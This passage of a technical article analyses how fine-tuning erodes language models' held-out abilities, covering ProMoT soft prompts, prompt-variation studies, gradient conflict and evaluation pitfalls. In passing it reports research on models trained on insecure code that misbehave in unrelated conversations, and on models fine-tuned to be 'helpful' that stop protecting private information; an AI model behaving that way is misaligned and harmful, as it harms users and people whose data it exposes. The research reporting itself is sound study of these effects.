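| English-Romanian | 3.92 | 0.54 | 18.81 |
| XSum | 2.35 | 0.34 | 5.04 |
| WikiLingua | 1.33 | 0.39 | 1.92 |
| Average | 18.75 | 20.81 | 26.31 |

The ordinary mixture model scored even lower on English-German translation with four example pairs than with one, although four pairs should make it clear which language the answer belongs in. The same extra examples more than doubled the pretrained model's German score. With four examples, ProMoT's summarization scores exceed the pretrained model's, but mostly because the pretrained model's scores fell. One likely reason for the drop is that the researchers cut summarization inputs to 1,024 tokens, and four news articles can easily exceed that.

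### What mixing adds to single-task training

The benefit of ordinary mixing is clearest on TriviaQA, where the model scored 0.15 after training on RTE alone, 0.03 after French translation alone and 15.76 after both, close to its original 17.58. On Web Questions, it scored 0.05 after either task alone and 9.70 after both, the same as its pretrained score. Unlike question answering, translation and summarization did not recover, with all four scores below 2.

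A plausible reason is that with RTE alone, favoring "True" and "False" on all inputs lowers the loss on every training example. In the mixture, the same change raises the loss on translation examples, so the model has to use the input to choose a format. A trivia question, which begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:", resembles neither training task, so the model may respond as it did before fine-tuning. A request for a German translation begins with "Translate English to", like every French example. Only the name of the language differs, and that name was always French in training, so the model didn't have to use it.

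This account does not fully explain why summarization scores collapsed. Summarization inputs begin with "Article:" and end with "One sentence summary:", and they do not look much like either training task. Perhaps a long passage of English was enough to make the model translate. After training on French alone, the model responded in French to at least one how-to guide instead of summarizing it.

ProMoT had already preserved question answering with one training task, so mixing added different things there. The next table compares its one-shot scores after training on each task alone and on both, rounded to one decimal:

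| Held-out task | ProMoT, RTE only | ProMoT, French only | ProMoT, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 66.1 | 41.1 | 83.9 |
| WiC | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 13.6 | 17.0 |
| Web Questions | 11.1 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| English-German | 2.0 | 15.5 | 18.8 |
| English-Romanian | 0.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| XSum | 7.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| WikiLingua | 4.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Average | 20.1 | 18.9 | 25.9 |

The German and Romanian gains clearly come from the French data, since training on RTE alone lowered both scores. The model trained on both tasks kept those gains and most of the question-answering ability that RTE training had preserved. Its summarization scores fall between those of the two single-task models, so adding French lowered them relative to training on RTE alone. CB scores were higher after training on both tasks than after training on either one. The gain over RTE alone was 18 points, but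 CB has only 56 test questions, so this amounts to ten more correct answers.

Wang and colleagues found that ProMoT had the same advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in other single-task runs. After training on OpenbookQA, the held-out average fell to zero with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 17.4, almost the pretrained level, with ProMoT. ProMoT also scored higher on OpenbookQA itself (81.6% against 77.2%). After training on SNLI, a larger entailment dataset, the held-out average was 16.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and 19.8 with ProMoT.

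The researchers trained on French translation for up to 20,000 steps and compared saved versions of the model with equal French scores. The ProMoT versions did better on the other language pairs and on classification, so the choice of stopping point does not seem to explain the difference.

### Training with solved examples

Putting a solved example before each training input improved the ordinary mixture model's scores on seven of the eight held-out tasks. English-Romanian rose from 1.52 to 5.62 and WikiLingua from 0.72 to 4.33. The example made little difference for ProMoT. On German, ordinary mixing with the example still scored about 15 BLEU lower than ProMoT.

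The gain for ordinary mixing conflicts with Lee and colleagues' theory that such training harms unseen tasks. But their model has a single target task, and solved examples also did not help mT5 on unrelated tasks when RTE was the only training task. When every training input belongs to the same task, an example gives the model little information that it could not already assume. In a mixture, the example also shows which task comes next, so the model may keep using it.

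### Which part of the method matters?

To find out why ProMoT works, Wang and colleagues changed one part at a time. They did this with RTE as the only training task, so the results bear on the mixture only indirectly. In the first variant, they trained the soft prompt and the weights together in a single stage. In the second, the prompt was a set of random vectors that never changed. The third used a solved RTE example in ordinary text instead of a soft prompt. The held-out scores are one-shot:

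| Method | RTE | CB | TriviaQA | Web Questions | English-German | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.06 | 73.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt and weights together | 90.97 | 83.93 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed random prompt | 92.06 | 83.93 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Text example | 90.97 | 78.57 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ProMoT | 92.78 | 66.07 | 17.64 | 11.07 | 2.02 | 7.02 |
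| ProMoT with text example | 93.86 | 83.93 | 17.82 | 10.14 | 2.26 | 6.94 |

All three variants almost completely lost the ability to answer questions, translate and summarize, so the extra parameters alone do not prevent this loss. ProMoT differs in that its prompt already makes the model perform the task before the weights start to change. A random prompt cannot do that, and a prompt trained alongside the weights does not learn to do it before they start to change.

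The test of the single-stage variant was not entirely fair, because it trained the prompt at a learning rate of 0.001, the rate used for the weights, whereas ProMoT's first stage uses 0.2. The prompt therefore had little chance to learn the format in place of the weights. The variant might have done better with a higher learning rate for the prompt.

Another difference is that the researchers removed ProMoT's prompt at test time, but every one-shot input still began with a solved example. The model trained with text examples had seen inputs like this in training. Its inputs on held-out tasks were therefore more familiar, which may have made it more likely to produce the trained format.

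Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the soft prompt in the first stage with LoRA, with French as the training task. This worked much less well. With rank 4, the model scored 1.87 BLEU on German and 2.89 on Romanian, compared with 15.52 and 18.54 with a soft prompt. Its TriviaQA score was 5.19, better than the 0.03 from ordinary fine-tuning but well below ProMoT's 13.63. Rank 2 gave similar results. They suggest that a soft prompt may work better because it resembles the format descriptions found in natural text. Another possibility is that LoRA alters the computation inside the layers, so weights trained around it fit poorly once it is removed. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

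### Could removing the prompt explain the gain?

ProMoT changes the input between training and testing. The model may simply associate its new behavior with the prompt, in which case any marker present throughout training and absent afterward would have the same effect.

The fixed random prompt comes closest to testing this idea. Removing it did not bring the old behavior back, assuming the researchers did remove it for the held-out tasks, as they did with ProMoT's prompt. The translation scores are also evidence against the idea. Without the prompts, the model scored 18.41 on translation into Romanian, while the pretrained model scored 1.82. The two scores should have been about the same if the model had tied everything it learned to the prompts.

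But the random-prompt test covers only one task. When the same random vectors precede every example, they carry no information, and the model can ignore them. In a mixture, a different random prompt for each task would identify each example's task, and the model might come to rely on it. Wang and colleagues did not run that control, so it is unclear how much of the mixture result comes from the prompts' training and how much from their identifying the task.

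Work on newer models has examined the same question using inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data and removes it at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered other kinds of questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained a new model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish half only. Tested without the instruction, this model reliably answered in French. Like a ProMoT prompt, the instruction already produces the behavior, so training changes the weights less to produce it.

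The wording mattered in another of their experiments, on models that learn to write insecure code and then misbehave in unrelated conversations. Instructions that described the bad behavior prevented most of this spread, while a similar instruction without the description did not. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports that irrelevant changes to training prompts had a much smaller effect than explicitly requesting the unwanted behavior. Both results are consistent with the failure of the random prompt in mT5.

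Other results give the skeptic more support. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated several of these experiments and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In some setups, training with these prompts was enough to partly or fully suppress a trained behavior when the prompts were absent, but in the Spanish setup it did not suppress the behavior at all. They conclude that tying behavior to the training prompt explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but they could not determine how much.

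Even a marker that all training examples share can have this effect. Chat models receive each message inside a fixed template that labels the speaker. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, tested eight open models on finding a sentence hidden in a long text. Most did worse after instruction tuning, but their error rates dropped considerably when the researchers removed the template. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in sequential training. Models that had learned to answer MMLU questions under one pair of labels, such as "Question" and "Answer", kept that behavior better when later math training used a different pair.

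Removing the prompt may therefore explain some of the question-answering ability that ProMoT preserved, but it cannot explain the gains in German and Romanian, which require learned weights that help without any prompt.

### How far the result extends

The mixture experiment used one model and two training tasks, and the researchers report a single score for each test rather than a spread over repeated runs. All their models had fewer than 15 billion parameters. The researchers also note that no theory guarantees how much of the format a prompt will absorb.

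The method also has practical drawbacks. Each prompt takes 5,000 steps to tune, so two tasks require 10,000 steps of prompt tuning before up to 1,000 steps of training on the weights. Prompt tuning needs less memory than full fine-tuning, but every step still runs the whole model. A developer must also decide for each incoming question whether to attach a prompt, and which one.

PaLM 8B, the only decoder-only model in the study, gives a weaker result. The researchers trained it on French alone:

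| PaLM 8B, one-shot | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44.69 | 37.09 | 42.11 |
| English-German | 23.85 | 3.77 | 19.33 |
| English-Romanian | 19.89 | 4.02 | 13.18 |
| XSum | 5.57 | 2.29 | 2.90 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 26.09 | 17.80 | 22.37 |

ProMoT avoided a little over half of the damage, but its average was still 3.72 points below the pretrained model's. The first stage may partly explain this. PaLM's soft prompt had 50 vectors instead of 100 and reached only 13.62 BLEU on French, compared with 33.04 for ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore left far more for the weights to learn than mT5's prompt did.

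PaLM could already translate into German and Romanian, and ProMoT training on French made it worse at both. The pretrained mT5, whose translations improved, had scored below 4 BLEU on each language, and in one published example it stopped in the middle of a German sentence. The French data may have helped partly by training mT5 to write complete translations, which would improve its output in any language it had already learned. If so, models that already write complete translations have less to gain.

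There appears to be no published replication of ProMoT on newer models, either with one task or with a mixture. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests the most similar method on Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. The method first trains a LoRA on data that show only an unwanted trait. It then freezes this LoRA and keeps it attached while training a second LoRA on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, it discards the first LoRA.

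One of the nine setups is similar to separating format from skill. The training answers were French text in a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. The method largely succeeded, but a plain-text instruction failed because the untrained model could not write in the cipher when asked. Across all nine setups, the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better the method is than the alternatives.

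LoRA may have worked better here than in ProMoT because of the training data. Riché and colleagues train their removable LoRA only on the trait they want to discard, whereas ProMoT's first stage trains on the whole task, format and content together.

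## How does the model know which task it is being given?

ProMoT's soft prompts are one way of marking an input with its task. A developer can also add no marker, put a fixed tag at the front, describe the task in words that vary between examples, or include a solved example. For an entailment question, the options look like this:

| Way of marking | Input |
|---|---|
| No prompt | The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs. The museum needed repairs. |
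| Fixed tag | rte sentence1: The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs. sentence2: The museum needed repairs. |
| Varied descriptions | The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs. Can we infer that the museum needed repairs? (Other examples use other wordings.) |
| Solved example | A different pair of sentences with its answer, then the museum pair |
| Soft prompt | A series of trained vectors, then the museum pair |

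The marker that identifies a training task only has to differ from the other tasks' markers, because the model can learn what each one means from the training examples. On a held-out task, the model must work out what to do from the input alone. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies of prompts.

### No prompts, fixed tags and varied prompts

Mueller and colleagues compared the first three options on GLUE, a set of English classification and similarity tasks. They trained a T5 model with fewer than 100 million parameters on eight tasks at once, for 20,000 steps of 16 examples each. For the varied version, they took four to seven wordings per task from a public collection and picked one at random for each example. The scores, averaged over three runs, are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100 for CoLA and STS-B and accuracies for the other tasks.

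| Task | What the model judges | Trained alone, no prompt | Mixture, no prompt | Mixture, fixed tags | Mixture, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 36.28 | 29.56 | 35.12 | 32.39 |
| SST | Is the film review positive? | 90.44 | 90.34 | 90.71 | 89.94 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 82.92 | 83.46 | 85.21 | 79.96 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 64.27 | 48.20 | 67.92 | 66.30 |
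| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 88.83 | 86.88 | 87.51 | 87.31 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 80.60 | 76.71 | 78.98 | 77.22 |
| MNLI-mm | The same, on other kinds of text | 81.27 | 76.40 | 79.73 | 77.87 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 86.87 | 85.08 | 86.30 | 86.25 |
| RTE | Entailment or not? | 59.33 | 50.99 | 68.47 | 65.61 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 73.7 |

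Without prompts, the mixture model did no better than chance on RTE and scored 16 points lower on STS-B than a model trained on that task alone. Both tasks present two sentences, as do MRPC and MNLI, so "entailment", "neutral", "equivalent" and "3.2" are all plausible answers when no prompt names the task. Film reviews are easier to recognize from their content, which may be why the SST score hardly changed. The MRPC score did not fall either, even though MRPC consists of sentence pairs, so the model can apparently identify some datasets by their style.

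Fixed tags gave the best result of the three on every task. Varied prompts scored lower than tags on all nine measures, by 5.3 points on MRPC and by 0.05 on QNLI. Each gap is weak evidence by itself; the 2.9 points on RTE, for example, are about eight questions out of 277. But because all nine gaps favor tags, varied prompts probably do perform slightly worse.

The table uses recalculated averages. For the mixture without prompts, Mueller and colleagues print an average of 50.99, which repeats the RTE score. For the models trained alone, they print 77.55, but the nine scores average 74.5. The second correction changes the conclusion about negative transfer. With fixed tags, the mixture scores one point higher on average than separate training, not two points lower as in the printed averages.

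### Answer words that several tasks share

Each prompt wording in the collection comes with its own answer words, so varying the prompts changed the answers as well as the questions. One wording might require the answer "duplicate" and another "yes". The lower scores could therefore come from the variety of questions, the variety of answers, or different tasks using the same answer words.

Mueller and colleagues tested the effect of shared answer words separately by replacing the class labels with random single characters. In one version, each character stood for only one class across the mixture; in the other, several tasks reused the same few characters. Models tended to be more accurate when their labels overlapped less, although the overlap had no visible effect on how much the tasks' gradients conflicted. One possible reason for the higher accuracy is that a unique label also identifies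 the task. A model that has learned that "q" occurs only in RTE cannot confuse an RTE answer with an MNLI one.

Meaningless labels probably work less well when data are scarce. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained models on between 4 and 256 RTE examples. The models learned much faster with "yes" and "no" as answers than with arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog". After 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22 points. Mueller and colleagues' models were trained on 320,000 examples in all, so they had far more opportunity to learn arbitrary labels.

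### Varied prompts on unseen tasks

Prompts matter in a different way when the model has never trained on the task. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, on 39 datasets. Volunteers had written several prompts for each one. The researchers then tested T0 without solved examples on 11 datasets from four held-out kinds of task. They varied the average number of prompts per training dataset and kept the number of training steps the same. Each score below is the median over all the test prompts for that dataset, and the last row averages the medians of all 11:

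| Held-out dataset | No prompted training | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts | 8.03 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.81 | 79.24 | 74.91 | 81.23 |
| CB | 33.93 | 50.89 | 64.29 | 78.57 |
| WiC | 50.24 | 54.94 | 54.94 | 57.21 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.71 | 57.22 | 58.80 | 60.46 |
| StoryCloze (the right ending to a story) | 48.85 | 93.00 | 95.88 | 94.71 |
| Average of 11 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 |

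The first prompt added 14 points, which was most of the gain. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 added another 2.7 points, raising the median on eight of the 11 datasets and lowering it on RTE. Much of that 2.7-point gain comes from CB, which has a very small test set, and without CB the gain is 1.6 points. Even with one prompt per dataset, the training data had some variety in prompts, because the mixture includes five sentiment datasets, each with its own prompt.

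The last column adds prompts that change the task itself, such as asking the model to write a question for a given answer. These prompts add new tasks as well as new wordings, so the final 2.5-point gain is not clear evidence that varied wording helps.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* compares kinds of prompt more directly, using versions of FLAN trained with no prompt, with a tag naming the task and dataset, or with natural-language instructions. The versions trained without instructions did substantially worse on held-out tasks. Fixed tags therefore worked poorly here, although they were the best choice in Mueller and colleagues' mixture. A tag for an unfamiliar dataset gives the model little information about the task, and a model trained only on tags has not been trained to follow sentences that describe a task.

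The FLAN researchers also found that using more prompts per dataset made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues suspect that T0 gained more from extra prompts because its prompts varied more in length and style. In one, a website administrator asks whether to merge two questions.

### Does the model read the prompt?

Better scores on unseen tasks do not prove that a model follows the meaning of its prompt. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for entailment. Some described the task correctly, some asked for a different task, some added an irrelevant sentence, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes, and others contained only the premise and hypothesis.

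After training on a few RTE examples, models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. They often did as well with misleading templates, which asked for either a related task or an unrelated one, though most models did worse with at least one of these two kinds. Models usually did much worse with templates that added no text. This fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that the model needed some marker, but a meaningless tag was enough.

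T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was the only model that distinguished proper instructions from every other kind of template without any examples. But it scored 78% on RTE when the template's question was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ may have recognized a pair of sentences followed by a yes-or-no question and responded with the most familiar kind of judgment.

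### Why the number of tasks may matter

Suppose a dataset has 2,500 examples and the developer replaces its tag with five wordings, so that each appears on about 500 examples per pass. If the model memorizes each prompt as a name for the task, it now has five names to learn instead of one, with fewer examples of each. With eight tasks, the model can easily memorize a few dozen names, and learning what the words mean would barely reduce the training loss further, so the variety adds work without much benefit.

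In a mixture of dozens of datasets with hundreds of prompts, the same words recur in many combinations. A model that learns what "summarize" or "is it true that" means can apply that knowledge to several datasets and to held-out tasks. Mueller and colleagues suggest that their nine tasks (counting MNLI's two test sets separately) may have been too few for varied prompts to improve the model's understanding of prompts.

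None of these studies varied both the number of tasks and the style of prompt, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. T0 is also more than a hundred times larger than Mueller and colleagues' model. In addition, Sanh and colleagues took T0's answer to be whichever permitted option it assigned the highest probability, so it could not lose points for answering in another task's format.

A newer study, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), suggests that varied prompts need not harm performance on the training tasks. Sadrieh fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a few dozen datasets, with either one prompt wording per dataset or about five. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on new examples of the training tasks, using the wording that worked best for each dataset. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference.

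| Model | One wording | Varied wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 65.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.3 | 70.1 |

All four models improved, including two much smaller than T0. However, the models given varied wordings trained for about five times as many steps, because they saw every example in each wording. The extra training could account for some of the gain.

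Generalization also depends on what varies in the prompt during training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) uses a card game in which the prompt sets the values of the jack, queen and king. A model can ignore these values if they never change during training. Varying them greatly improved performance on unseen rules and slightly raised accuracy on the original rules. The model then had to read the values in the prompt to answer correctly, which it would not have to do if only the wording varied.

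### Solved examples and soft prompts as markers

A solved example shows the answer format as well as the task, but a weak model may be unable to use it. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) tested models on held-out tasks with four solved examples in the input. With the examples, the untuned Llama3.2-1B's ROUGE-L score rose from 5.1 to 19.2, far below the 47.9 it reached after fine-tuning with one prompt wording per dataset. Qwen3-8B scored 66.0 with the examples, 63.4 after fine-tuning with one wording per dataset, and 67.3 after the best training with varied wordings.

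Examples from several tasks can also make it unclear which task is meant. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) combined examples of a composite task with examples of the simpler tasks that make it up, and the simpler-task examples lowered performance. Labeling each example with its task raised accuracy by 1 to 5 percent but did not eliminate the drop.

With soft prompts, the need for a tag depends on whether each task has its own vectors. Pouramini and Faili (2025), in *CrossPT*, trained soft prompts for GLUE tasks on a frozen T5 model. Removing the text tags caused a notable drop in performance when all tasks shared one soft prompt, but sometimes improved performance when each task also had its own. They suggest that without tags, the shared vectors learn what the tasks have in common and the private vectors learn the differences.

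### Do different wordings interfere with each other?

Training on several wordings may produce conflicting updates even within one task. Sadrieh measured this by putting the same examples into every wording and computing a separate gradient for each wording $l$. Let $g_l$ be that gradient, $\bar g$ the average over wordings and $T$ the number of wordings. The study reports three main measures:

- The cosine similarity between pairs of gradients shows how closely their directions agree.
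- Sign conflict is the share of parameters that at least one wording would increase and another would decrease.
- Cancellation is the share of the gradients' average length that disappears when training averages them:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l} \lVert g_l \rVert}$$

In Llama3.2-1B, the average cosine similarity across pairs of wordings was 0.54, and the lowest was 0.29. Sign conflict stayed between 56% and 62% throughout training, and cancellation between 19% and 22%. Llama3.1-8B, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, gave similar figures, with a sign conflict of 63%.

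The sign conflict is less severe than it sounds, because a parameter counts as conflicting if even one wording differs in sign from the rest. If the signs for five wordings were random, about 94% of parameters would be in conflict. The cancellation figure adds little information beyond the cosine, since the average of five equal-length gradients with a pairwise cosine of 0.54 is 20% shorter than each gradient. The part that cancels may also be only what is specific to each wording, which a model should not learn anyway.

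The sign conflict was greatest in the first layers and declined with depth. In Llama3.1-8B, it was 23 percentage points lower in the last layers than in the first. It was about the same in attention and MLP layers. Sadrieh suggests that early layers depend more on the surface form of the text, while later layers use more abstract representations that the different wordings share.

### Attempts to make wording matter less

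Sadrieh compared several ways of training on multiple wordings. The simplest methods change only how examples are grouped into batches. Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE change the gradients. Prompt-TIES first drops the smallest gradient values, while Prompt-DARE drops random ones. For each parameter, both then find the sign with the larger total across wordings and average only the gradients that have that sign. PPCL adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between wordings. CoIN adds a loss that pulls together the internal representations of the same example in different wordings.

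The table gives results on held-out tasks for the two small models. "Variation" is the variance of the score across wordings, averaged over questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording. Lower variation is better.

| Training method | Llama3.2-1B score | Llama3.2-1B variation | Qwen3-0.6B score | Qwen3-0.6B variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 48.1 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 0.133 |
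| All wordings, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| One wording per batch | 54.0 | 0.115 | 53.9 | 0.124 |
| All wordings of an example in one batch | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 0.056 |
| PPCL | 52.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 0.143 |
| CoIN | 51.0 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 0.130 |

Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest average score on all four models except Llama3.2-1B. But Sadrieh and Štefánik found that using one wording per batch gave the most reliable gains on the worst wording, raising Llama3.2-1B's score there from 21.0 to 36.3. The two studies come from the same project and use nearly the same data, so the better schedule probably depends on details of the setup.

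Putting all wordings of an example in one batch gave weaker results, which both studies attribute to conflicting gradients. But Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, which use the same batches and remove the sign conflict, had lower average scores on both small models. The cause may instead be that each batch contains fewer distinct examples.

The two methods did cut the variation roughly in half, but that benefit depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh scored the models by which permitted answer they gave the highest probability, Prompt-TIES had a variation of 0.151 on Llama3.2-1B, compared with 0.165 for shuffling, and the two variations were almost equal on Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the improvement may therefore come from how the model writes its answer rather than which answer it ranks highest.

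On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the advantage largely disappeared. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, citing work on the difficulty of merging separately trained LoRA updates. That explanation fits less well here, because the gradients from every wording were applied to the same LoRA matrices. Only the large models used LoRA, so model size could also be the cause.

PPCL gave the lowest variation on Llama3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-0.6B it did worse than training on a single wording. On both Llama models, it made the output probabilities more consistent for training tasks but not for held-out ones. CoIN brought representations together at the end of the answer, where it applies its loss, but had little effect at the end of the prompt, where the model begins to answer. Moving the loss to the end of the prompt aligned the representations there, but the held-out score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B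 and 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B.

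## What do one-shot tests on held-out tasks show that training-task scores miss?

Training-task scores show how well a model learned what its developers trained it to do. One-shot tests on held-out tasks measure what happened to its other abilities, but each score combines several of them. The model must recognize the task from the instruction and the solved example, it must have the skill, and it must write the answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. For a question with a free-text answer, the chance of scoring a point is roughly

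$$P(\text{point}) = P(\text{recognizes task}) \times P(\text{knows answer} \mid \text{recognizes task}) \times P(\text{accepted form} \mid \text{knows answer})$$

Suppose these three values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 before fine-tuning (all numbers here are invented). The model then scores about 40%. If fine-tuning cuts the last value to 0.1, the score drops to 4.5%. The score would also drop to 4.5% if the model still wrote its answers correctly but had forgotten eight ninths of the answers it knew. The two models would need different repairs despite having the same score.

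### Right answers that score zero

Wang and colleagues asked mT5 for the headquarters of Harley-Davidson, with "Milwaukee" as the reference answer. The pretrained model and the ProMoT model both wrote "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", which is correct but scores zero on exact match. The model fine-tuned on French gave the same answer surrounded by questions. Wang and colleagues' program cuts the output at the second marker such as "Q:", which leaves in the question before the answer. A rule that accepted any output containing the reference would have given all three models a point.

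On classification tasks, the scoring program checks only the first token of the output, so "The answer is True" counts as wrong even when the correct answer is "True". A good French translation of an English sentence gets almost no BLEU points when the reference is German, even though only the target language is wrong.

A one-shot test is also weak evidence of whether a model can learn from examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition, in which a model uses examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it works out a new rule from them. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets, using examples with correct labels, random labels, or abstract symbols in place of the labels. Random labels can only help a model recognize the task, while abstract symbols require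 it to learn which symbol stands for which label.

With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters did better than guessing after eight examples, but larger models and more examples barely helped. With abstract symbols such as "@" as labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. A single example cannot teach such a rule because it shows the symbol for only one class. One-shot scores therefore mostly reflect task recognition and existing skill, and a model could lose much of its ability to learn from examples without its score falling much.

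### What the eight-task average hides

In Wang and colleagues' mixture of RTE and English-French translation, the average over the eight held-out tasks rose from 17.52 to 20.06 with ordinary mixing and to 25.88 with ProMoT. The next table breaks these gains down by task:

| Held-out task | Ordinary mixing minus pretrained | ProMoT minus ordinary mixing |
|---|---|---|
| CB | +33.93 | +3.57 |
| WiC | +1.41 | +0.31 |
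| TriviaQA | −1.82 | +1.23 |
| Web Questions | 0.00 | +0.34 |
| English-German | −3.09 | +17.95 |
| English-Romanian | −0.30 | +16.89 |
| XSum | −5.97 | +4.06 |
| WikiLingua | −3.87 | +2.17 |
| Sum | +20.29 | +46.52 |
| Sum divided by 8 | +2.54 | +5.82 |

The CB gain is larger than the whole sum in the first column. The eight pretrained scores add up to 140.19 and the eight ordinary-mixing scores to 160.48, so the averages without CB are

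$$\frac{140.19 - 46.43}{7} = 13.39 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{160.48 - 80.36}{7} = 11.45$$

Ordinary mixing therefore lowered the average of the other seven tasks by about two points. With four solved examples in the input, the average without CB also fell, from 14.03 to 12.05.

The model answered 45 of CB's 56 questions correctly, up from 26. That gain is unlikely to be an accident of which questions the test contains, but it shows transfer to a near copy of RTE. The average weights every task equally, so one CB question counts as much as about 300 of TriviaQA's 17,210. ProMoT beats ordinary mixing by two questions on CB, but with four examples it trails by two.

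WiC distorts the average in a different way. Random guessing gives a score of about 50 on WiC, which adds more than 6 points to an eight-task average. The pretrained model did no better than chance on WiC, but that score makes up over a third of its 17.52 average.

ProMoT's advantage is also concentrated in the two translation tasks, which contribute 34.84 (17.95 + 16.89) of the 46.52 points in the second column, or about three quarters. Its average lead on the other six tasks is 1.9 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ProMoT helps a model trained on French translate into other languages, but weaker evidence that it protects abilities in general.

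Even so, the training-task scores would not have shown any of this, because the two methods' scores differ by only three of 277 RTE questions and 0.6 BLEU. A developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to choose ProMoT and would not have known that the ordinary model could hardly write German.

### Steady scores, worse behavior

Newer models also show damage that the usual scores miss. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100,000 worked solutions to math problems. They compared the model after three passes through the data and after ten. Two of the eight tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems), resemble the training data. The other six are also mostly mathematical but differ more from it.

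| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 28.5 |
| Average of six other tests | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K with an added opening sentence | 74.1 | 72.4 |

The last row is an average over four harmless additions to the prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." They lowered the first model's score by 1.5 points and the second's by 4.0. The second model's answers also varied less, so it gained less from making several attempts at a problem.

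Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorization. Its main symptom is a rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference solution:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution. Perplexity on GSM8K was about 4.5 times as high after the tenth pass as after the third, while accuracy had hardly changed. A math problem usually has several valid solutions, and the model can reach the right answer through one of them while assigning very little probability to the others.

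The drop on the other tests is less clear than it looks from the average. Nearly half of it comes from science questions in MMLU, where the score fell from 17.9 to 12.0. These questions have four options, so guessing would score 25. Both models must often have given answers the scoring program couldn't read, and part of the decline may come from worse formatting rather than worse reasoning. Without MMLU, the average drops by only 1.2 points, and the later model did better on one of the six tests.

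A larger effect appears in Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*. They built 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two answers. In the "helpful" version, the assistant draws on emails, files and other accessible information without asking. In the control version, it asks first. They fine-tuned six models on each version and tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which an assistant has come across private information and must decide whether to pass it on. Scores are the percentage of situations in which the model protects the information:

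| Model | Before | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
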